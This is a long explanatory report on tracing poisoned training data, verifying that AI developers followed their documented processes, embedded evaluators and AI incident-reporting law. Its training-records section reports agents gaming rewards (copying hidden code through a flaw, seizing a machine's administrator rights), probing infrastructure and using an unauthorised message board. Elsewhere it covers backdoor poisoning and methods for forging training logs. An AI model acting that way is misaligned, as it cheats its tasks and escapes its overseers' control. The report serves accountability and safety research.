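xAI said it had investigated thoroughly, but did not name the person or explain how it traced the edit. The precise time suggests that it had some record of changes. The record helped xAI to explain the problem afterwards, but the review process had failed to stop the edit from going live.

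It was the second such case in three months. In February, users had found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

After the May edit, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not edit a prompt without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders compare versions, but they still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

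These measures did not prevent another failure in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. This time xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. The update had been live for about 16 hours and had brought back some old instructions. Engineers found the responsible lines by removing parts of the instructions and testing the results. A company that controls changes to the main prompt therefore also needs to control any other software that can add text to it.

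### Which models inherit a poisoned dataset?

Development records are most obviously useful when a developer discovers a problem in something it has already used. Suppose a developer learns that version 7 of its web-text dataset contains 250 poisoned documents that were not in version 6. It needs to know which models and products the poisoned documents could have affected.

It can answer this with a lineage record, which lists what each item came from. It first finds everything trained directly on version 7. It then finds every model that started from those models' weights or learned from their outputs, and every product that used any of them. It repeats the search until nothing new appears.

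| Item | What the records show | Could the poison have reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Trained on version 6 | No |
| Model B | Trained on version 7 | Yes |
| Checkpoint of B at 40% of training | Had read about 100 of the 250 documents | Yes, though perhaps too few to matter |
| B-chat | Started from B's weights | Yes |
| A-mini | Started from A's weights, then trained on B-chat's answers | Yes, through the answers |
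| Customer support assistant | Uses B-chat | Yes |
| Shopping app | Uses "latest", which meant B-chat from 10 to 24 May and A otherwise | Yes, for two weeks |

A-mini is easy to miss because it was never trained on version 7. Its risk is probably lower than B-chat's because A and B are separate base models, but *Phantom Transfer* shows that a different base model doesn't guarantee safety. The shopping app is also easy to miss, because in June it would look safe to anyone who checked only which model it was using at the time.

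The table shows which items the poison could have reached, but the developer still has to test them for the backdoor. It can test with the trigger from the poisoned documents instead of guessing one. It can also withdraw B-chat immediately and leave A alone. Without the lineage record, it would have to test or withdraw everything.

OpenAI faced a version of this problem after the July 2026 attack. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped training and using models derived from the main one. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. A complete list of the family's checkpoints and where each was running should have revealed this one sooner.

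A lineage record should also include the environments a model trained in. According to OpenAI, the research agents that built the new message board on 8 July had trained while the earlier one was available. Replacing the server removed the old messages but could not remove anything the agents had learned from using such a channel in training.

### From a bad answer back to the data

The developer in the example started with a known bad dataset, but an investigator after an incident often starts with a bad output and has to work backwards. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) introduced a method for doing this with poisoned classifiers.

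The method starts from one input on which the attack succeeded. It groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then makes the model approximately forget one group at a time. If the attack still works without a group, the method rules that group out. It divides the remaining examples into smaller groups and repeats the process until only the suspected poison is left.

Shan and colleagues tested the method against six kinds of attack on models that classified images or malware. It found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Those models were far smaller than today's language models, and the method requires the original training data.

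*OLMoTrace* (2025) finds passages in a language model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, searching trillions of tokens within seconds. It can do this for the OLMo models because their developer publishes the training data. A match shows that the model could have learned the passage from that source, but not that it did.

Some bad answers come from a document the model looked up while answering. *RAGForensics*, also from 2025, retrieves documents related to the bad answer and uses a language model to identify the poisoned ones. This search is much smaller, particularly if the transcript already lists the documents the model read.

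Text matching would not help trace a trait that passed through numbers or innocent answers. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier to sort examples into clean data and four kinds of poison, and it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An investigator would probably have to rely on the developer's record of which teacher model produced the data.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

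OpenAI's review after July shows what training records can add to incident records. The company searched the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past training and test runs. Much of this training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the software makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

Some of the rewarded behaviour was cheating. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the code into its answer and received the reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

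OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the July models, and that probing of the surrounding infrastructure had increased during one of those runs. Agents did not send each other unauthorised messages much more often, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Investigators could not have seen these trends in the July transcripts, which record only what the finished models did.

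The trends fit OpenAI's explanation that rewards reinforced the behaviour, but do not prove it. A model also becomes more capable during training, so it may find more flaws whether or not earlier cheating was rewarded. OpenAI could test this by repeating part of the training without rewarding episodes that involved cheating. Its probing results cover only part of one run, and the outside investigators' remit did not include the months of training before the attack.

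The evidence accumulated while the models were still in training. OpenAI says that its monitoring of chains of thought had focused more on agents writing code for its own staff than on research runs like these. It has since extended the monitoring to the training of its most capable models, and plans to set thresholds for when staff must contain a problem at once, correct it during the run, or fix it before the next run.

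## Can a developer prove that it followed its documented process?

OpenAI plans to set thresholds for when its staff should stop or correct a training run, but outsiders will want to know whether the staff kept to them. The same goes for any process a developer describes, including which data it used and which tests it ran before release. A developer can already prove some of this, mostly the parts that involve particular files and people, but it can't yet prove that a whole training run of commercial size went as described.

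### From promises to proofs

A written statement is the weakest evidence that a developer followed its process. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices fit Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outsiders can later hold the company to the document, but they can't tell from it what staff do. Statements about training data are often vaguer. According to *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), developers tend to make general claims about their data that nobody can verify.

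| Evidence | What an outsider can check | How a dishonest developer could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | What the company promised | Break the promise |
| Internal records, such as tickets and test results | Whether the records agree with each other | Write or edit them afterwards |
| Signed records | Who vouched for which files, and whether the files have changed since | Sign something false |
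| Re-execution by an auditor | Whether the recorded inputs lead to the recorded result | Hide a false step where the auditor doesn't look |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether an exactly stated calculation gives the stated result | Prove a statement that leaves out what matters |

The order is only a rough guide. A flawless proof of an irrelevant statement is worth less than an honest set of test results.

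### A signed chain from dataset to product

Suppose the developer from the lineage example trains model B on version 7 of its dataset, and its written process requires a safety test before deployment. The developer can use in-toto, an open-source framework for recording the steps that produce software. An in-toto attestation contains the names and hashes of files, a claim about them, and a signature that covers both.

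The developer also signs a layout, which lists the required steps and whose key may sign each one. The hashes below are invented.

| Step | Who signs | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the dataset | Data team | Raw files, filtering code | Dataset version 7 (5a90) |
| Train | Training platform | 5a90, training code, settings | Checkpoint (e3d8) |
| Test and approve | Safety team | e3d8 | Test report and approval for e3d8 |
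| Deploy | Serving platform | e3d8, approval | Product that runs e3d8 |

Anyone with the layout and the attestations can check that the right key signed each step and that the hashes match from one step to the next. If someone swaps the checkpoint after the safety test, the deployed checkpoint's hash won't match e3d8. The check also fails if the test report is missing. A similar rule would have stopped the retailer's untested change to its order lookup from going live.

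The data team's signature proves that someone with the team's key vouched for exactly these files, but not that the files came from where the team claims or that they are clean, since the hash covers the 250 poisoned documents too.

For the training step, the developer can follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for how securely an organisation builds software. At build level 1, the developer provides a record of how it made the software. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs that record. At level 3, the service also isolates each job and keeps the signing key away from the people who run jobs, so a single dishonest engineer can't forge a record. But if the developer owns the training platform, it controls the signing key even at level 3.

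The signed training record may also be incomplete, because SLSA requires only a best effort at listing every input. A training script could download a second dataset while it runs, and the record might omit it. Cutting the job off from the internet would help. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now considers this the responsible way to train frontier models, although its reason is containment. SLSA is also designed for software builds, which usually finish in minutes or hours, but engineers may restart a training run many times over several months, and each restart needs its own record.

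For the checkpoint, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes each of the model's files and signs a list of the hashes. It can sign through Sigstore, a free signing service. The signer logs in with an ordinary account and receives a certificate valid for only a few minutes, and Sigstore records the signature in a public Merkle-tree log. There is no long-lived key to steal, and a company can watch the log for signatures that someone else has made in its name. However, the signature shows only which account signed the weights, so a model with a backdoor can still have a valid signature.

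The last signature shows that the serving platform reported loading e3d8, but not that a given answer came from those weights. To check that, a customer would have to rerun the model on logged outputs. The signature also needs to cover the system prompt and any code that adds to the prompt, because a signature on Grok's weights alone would have stayed valid through all the changes to Grok's instructions.

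A valid signature does not rule out tampering during the build. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into the company's build process, and SolarWinds signed the result as its own software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and checking the signature would not have warned them.

An AI bill of materials lists a model's datasets, base models, software and licences. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for AI models and datasets. The list could serve as a lineage record, but it is still a declaration, and signing it only shows who made it. If nobody recorded that A-mini was trained on B-chat's answers, the list will look complete without that entry.

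### Repeating parts of the training

An outsider can test the platform's account of a training job by repeating some of the work. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do this, mainly for outsourced training and for ownership disputes, in which a company has to show that it trained a model that someone else claims.

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the software measures the model's error on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it:

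*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − *η* · ∇*L*(*W*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *W*ᵢ stands for the weights after step *i*. The gradient, ∇*L*, gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *η* sets the step size.

The developer logs the starting weights, the weights at regular intervals, the examples in each batch and the training settings. To check an interval, the verifier loads the weights logged at its start, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the weights logged at its end. Differences in hardware and rounding mean the two rarely match exactly, so the verifier accepts any result within a set tolerance.

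Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who had only the final weights would need at least as much computation to forge such a log as the original training took, because the thief would have to work backwards through the training. Other researchers later found ways to forge logs without working backwards.

#### How to forge the log

One attack exploits the tolerance. If a single weight has to go from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, the forger can invent 21 checkpoints, each 0.05 apart, and alter the training examples so that they barely move the weight. A verifier who retrains from the checkpoint at 0.40 gets about 0.40, while the log records 0.45 for the next checkpoint. The gap is within the tolerance, so the false segment passes.

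Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only when the verifier allowed long gaps between checkpoints, which require a looser tolerance. They then developed attacks that needed less computation and worked in more settings. To reduce computation, Jia and colleagues had checked only the largest changes to the weights, expecting forgeries to show up there. A forger can therefore include a few large, genuine changes for the verifier to check, and fake the rest. Choosing segments at random would prevent this, but the verifier would still need some tolerance. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can design a provably secure version without a much better understanding of how training behaves.

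A forger can also lie about the training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing some training examples with others that change the weights in almost the same way. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that this could make a model appear both to have trained on an example and not to have trained on it. It also finds that existing forgeries of this kind are easy to detect because the weight changes don't match closely enough. The attack is therefore a bigger concern when the check tolerates larger mismatches.

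#### Checking the data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises a simpler trick, in which the developer trains on private data before starting the log, so every logged segment would be genuine.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer commit to a random seed before training. If the starting weights have to come from that seed, the verifier can regenerate them and check whether the log starts at the beginning of training. The commitment also makes it harder for the developer to choose convenient random numbers afterwards.

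The other test uses the fact that a model temporarily overfits to examples it has just seen, predicting them unusually well. Suppose the developer claims that segment 40 used a certain set of documents. The verifier measures the model's error on those documents before and after the segment. If the error falls from 2.10 to 2.05, while the error on similar unseen documents falls only to 2.09, the claim is plausible. If both fall to 2.09, the model probably trained on something else.

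Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. That is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that they would catch new ones. A test of average error might also miss a few hundred poisoned documents in a segment with millions of clean ones.

#### Exact reruns

The verifier wouldn't need a tolerance if the rerun gave exactly the same weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh achieved this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). Their method does the calculations at higher precision than it needs and rounds the results. The developer also records which way borderline cases were rounded so that the verifier can round them the same way. Three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for an image model and for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

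If the developer and the auditor disagree about the final weights, they can compare hashes of the middle checkpoint, then of the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 10,000 checkpoints, they need at most 14 comparisons to find the segment where the two runs first diverged. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run first, which few auditors could afford for a frontier model.

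### How many segments should an auditor rerun?

An auditor can save most of that cost by rerunning a random sample. Suppose 5% of the segments in a log are false. Each random choice has a 95% chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance that 60 choices find at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

In a run of 10,000 segments, the auditor repeats only 0.6% of the training. The developer must hand over hashes of all the checkpoints before learning which segments the auditor will choose. Otherwise, it could correct any false segments among them before the audit. The calculation also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If it does so only half the time, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 78%.

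Sampling is much worse at finding small deceptions. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 60 reruns have a 0.6% chance of including it, and the auditor would need to rerun 9,500 for a 95% chance. The auditor would very likely catch a developer that secretly used a different dataset, but probably not an insider who slipped 250 poisoned documents into one segment.

The checkpoints also take up a lot of space. A model with 100 billion weights might need 12 bytes per weight, including the optimiser's working values, or 1.2 terabytes per checkpoint. Ten thousand of these would fill 12 petabytes, which is expensive to store but only about a quarter of the data OpenAI was searching after the July attack. Secrecy may be the bigger obstacle, since a developer is unlikely to let its checkpoints leave its premises. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists two unsolved problems with proof-of-learning: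 its overhead for large models and its weakness against determined forgers.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can use a built-in secret key to sign a statement of exactly which program they have loaded. A developer could run its training inside the protected part of such a chip and have the program sign the hashes of the data and the final weights. The auditor would then need to trust the chip's maker, but not the developer's account of what ran. The signature wouldn't show that the program was well designed or that the data was clean.

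This protection can greatly slow the training of large models, because the many chips involved have to encrypt the data they constantly exchange. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee and colleagues found that with four protected Nvidia GPUs, each training step took about eight times as long on average, and about 41 times as long in the worst case. These tests were far smaller than a frontier run, which uses thousands of chips. Newer chips encrypt the links between them in hardware, which should reduce the delay.

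The developer also has the chips in its own building. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. Anyone with such a key can sign false statements about what the processor ran. A company that rents servers can probably trust the cloud provider not to do this. An auditor has less reason to trust the machine's owner, because the owner is the party being audited.

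### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a calculation gives a stated result without revealing the secret inputs. In principle, the developer could prove every training step this way while keeping its weights and data private.

Directly proving the training of a large language model is impractical with current techniques, according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *zkLLMPoT*. They cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an old and small image model. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove.

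Their own method instead lets a developer prove how the finished model scores on a test text. The developer first makes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which prevents it from changing them later. The auditor chooses the text only after that, because a developer that knew the test in advance could train the model to pass.

The computation required no longer depends on how long the training took. For text of 512 tokens, generating the proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking them took less than half a second. These October 2026 figures cover the main operations, measured separately, so a complete proof could take longer. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, and this copy may not behave exactly like the released version.

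Despite its name, *zkLLMPoT* verifies how a model performs on an auditor's test, not how the developer trained it. A model trained on either version 6 or version 7 of the dataset could pass, because the auditor is unlikely to include the backdoor's trigger in the test. The method could be useful for checking a claimed test score on a model whose weights are secret.

### Sending someone to look

Much of a documented process consists of human judgment rather than calculation. A developer might promise that a senior person will read the safety results before release and delay the model if the results look bad. A signature can show that this person approved the release, but somebody has to ask questions to find out whether they read the results.

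*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for independent audits of AI companies. They range from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would let a reader tell how thorough a company's audit was.

The most ambitious attempt so far is to embed independent evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to do this on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow decisions as staff make them and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Later in September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator,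 according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

#### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has come closer to the pledge. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds the details in the table below.

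OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last three also study how AI models behave or work internally. The terms differ a lot.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, but can require narrowly defined redactions |
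| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff have four months with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff have six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

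Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors' staff and chooses which of its employees they can talk to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's terms confirm the point about staff approval.

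The pilots could still uncover a good deal. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within it. Apollo Research plans to investigate whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' controls, a question OpenAI's own review could not settle (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR, Apollo and Goodfire can all say publicly how restrictions affected their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

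One of Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. So if an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a test, the public might learn only that OpenAI declined to answer a question about it.

Employees also have to feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October. Two of them believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

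Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another concern. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. But Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article also cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

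There are also no agreed rules on publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports on 5 October, though each disputed parts of that account. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Transluce's staff weren't due to start until early December, so its pilot can't yet show whether OpenAI follows its own process.

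### Safety cases before training

An auditor also needs something definite to check. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

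In a safety case for a training run, a developer might claim that the agents can't reach the internet, and support this with the network settings, the results of attempted escapes and evidence that the monitors were working. An auditor could then challenge each part. After July, OpenAI would also have had to explain why a shared package store didn't undermine the claim.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

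By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or deployment. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is more than a proposal, but the evidence is still mainly OpenAI's own statement. Transluce will be able to read some of the safety-case documents, which should give outsiders a first indication of how good the safety cases are.

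### The paperwork objection

Critics worry that documentation rewards people for producing documents instead of making systems safer. The crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 is some evidence for this. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors, missed the key dangers and left open about 40% of the hazards it listed. People had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so the safety case became a box-ticking exercise.

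OpenAI's governance framework is a milder example. It covers loss of control and incident response, and OpenAI published it about two days after an internal team saw agents using the unauthorised message board. Having the framework didn't ensure that the warning reached the right people, though the timing doesn't show that writing it distracted anyone.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and written more closely with the people who used the aircraft. The people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case already believed the aircraft was safe, and nobody tested the case hard enough. A log that the training software writes automatically adds little paperwork, and an auditor can check whether it is false by rerunning a segment of the training.

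That reply works less well for judgements, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because an auditor can't rerun the meeting where the judgement was made. The auditor can still make box-ticking harder by picking a past release at random, asking for its test report the same day, and interviewing the person who approved the release about what the report said.

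## What does the law require to be logged, kept and reported?

An auditor can read the test report for a randomly chosen past release only if someone kept it. EU law will require such reports to be kept for some AI systems, but most of its record-keeping rules do not yet apply as of December 2026. US state AI safety laws focus on the largest developers and on incident reports, and cover logs much less.

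### Records of high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed record-keeping rules for high-risk systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, judge whether people can repay a loan, or keep a medical device safe. The Act uses the term "provider" for the organisation that develops such a system and puts it on the market.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation, before a system goes on sale, showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include where the training data came from, what the provider changed over the system's life, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation for ten years, according to Flux Point Studios, a software vendor. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026),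 which amended the Act in July, lets smaller companies use a simplified form.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the log should help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use.

The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. For other systems, the provider decides what to record.

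Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*. An investigator examining a system in its third year should therefore be able to read how the provider tested it, but might find no record of what it did in its first year.

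#### The new dates

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the dates moved mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

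The Act will exempt high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The test of a significant design change could be hard to apply to AI agents. A new system prompt can change an agent's behaviour a lot, but it isn't obvious that a court would call it a change of design.

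### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The Act's definition, quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

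The provider has to report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the latest dates, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- ten days for a death
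- fifteen days for anything else

The first report can be incomplete, which makes the two-day deadline more realistic. The provider must then investigate, but it has to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. In the refund case, the provider would have to tell the authority before rewriting the agent's scaffolding to see whether the error went away. The rule doesn't appear to prevent a company from switching an agent off.

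Companies that already report incidents under equivalent rules have less to report under Article 73. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the example of critical infrastructure covered by NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. An electricity company would report a power cut under NIS 2, and would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73.

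People can disagree about which incidents are "serious". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of applying this threshold uniformly as a key problem. The Commission was required by the Act to publish guidance by 2 August 2025, but did not publish even a draft until late September.

The duty in Article 73 is formally in force in December 2026, but it probably won't apply to any systems until December 2027. The amending law did not postpone the article, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date stayed the same. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed.

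### The logging standard

A standard could supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

The main candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final draft, the last stage before publication. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft.

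DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from the German standards institute, shows that Europe plans to adopt ISO/IEC 24970 as its own standard. An earlier entry in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date. If the standard is published then, providers of recruitment and credit systems will have less than six months to adapt their logs to the European version before the rules apply, so a company that waits for the final text could easily run out of time.

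### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind most agents. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act classes the most powerful models as posing systemic risk, and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, and to secure the model and its infrastructure.

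The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines where the Act says "without undue delay". Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

| What the model helped to cause | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
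| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | Within 5 days |
| A death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | Within 15 days |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. After the first report, a signatory has to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report should cover the chain of events, the model involved, the harm and the root cause, as far as the signatory knows them. The signatory keeps its incident records for at least five years.

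Under the Code, signatories should also look for incidents, for example by following reports from users and from companies that build on their models. This matters because the reporting deadlines start only when the company knows that its model was involved. Anthropic's transcripts from April contained evidence of a break-in, but nobody read them for about three months, and such a deadline would not have started during that time.

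In August 2026 the Commission also made requests about security practices. Under the Act, it can ask a model's provider for documents and other information it needs to check compliance, and can fine a provider that supplies false information. The Commission can make these requests before anyone has reported harm, and can ask about matters that an incident report might leave out, such as whether the company had warnings and what it did with them.

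### Models that never leave the laboratory

The July attack exposed a possible gap in these rules, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, so the duty to report may not have covered the research model.

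The Act's wording supports this reading. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The definition of "putting into service" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* includes a company's own use of a system in the EU. So the Act could cover a recruitment system that a laboratory builds for its own office in Paris, even if nobody else uses it. It has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. It also excludes research, testing and development before release, which fairly describes a test like ExploitGym.

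Article 55 arguably covers the incident. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, and the article does not require an incident involving a released model to have happened at a customer's site. OpenAI could reply that a test with the usual safeguards switched off is still research, even when the model is for sale.

The other argument comes from the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. Recital 97 exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, but only if this does not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, yet models used only for research before release are exempt.

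The Next Web is probably right about the research model, although no court has ruled on this. The case for a duty to report is much stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that duty applied, the Code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach would have run from about 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, to 25 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, but a public statement is not a report to the AI Office with a root cause and follow-ups.

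The gap matters because an agent that escapes from a test can harm the same people as one run by a customer, and may have fewer safeguards. Lawmakers could close the gap by basing the duty on how much computing went into a model, or on what it did, rather than on whether it is for sale.

### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether or not they have released the models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

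The definition of an incident is narrow, though. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

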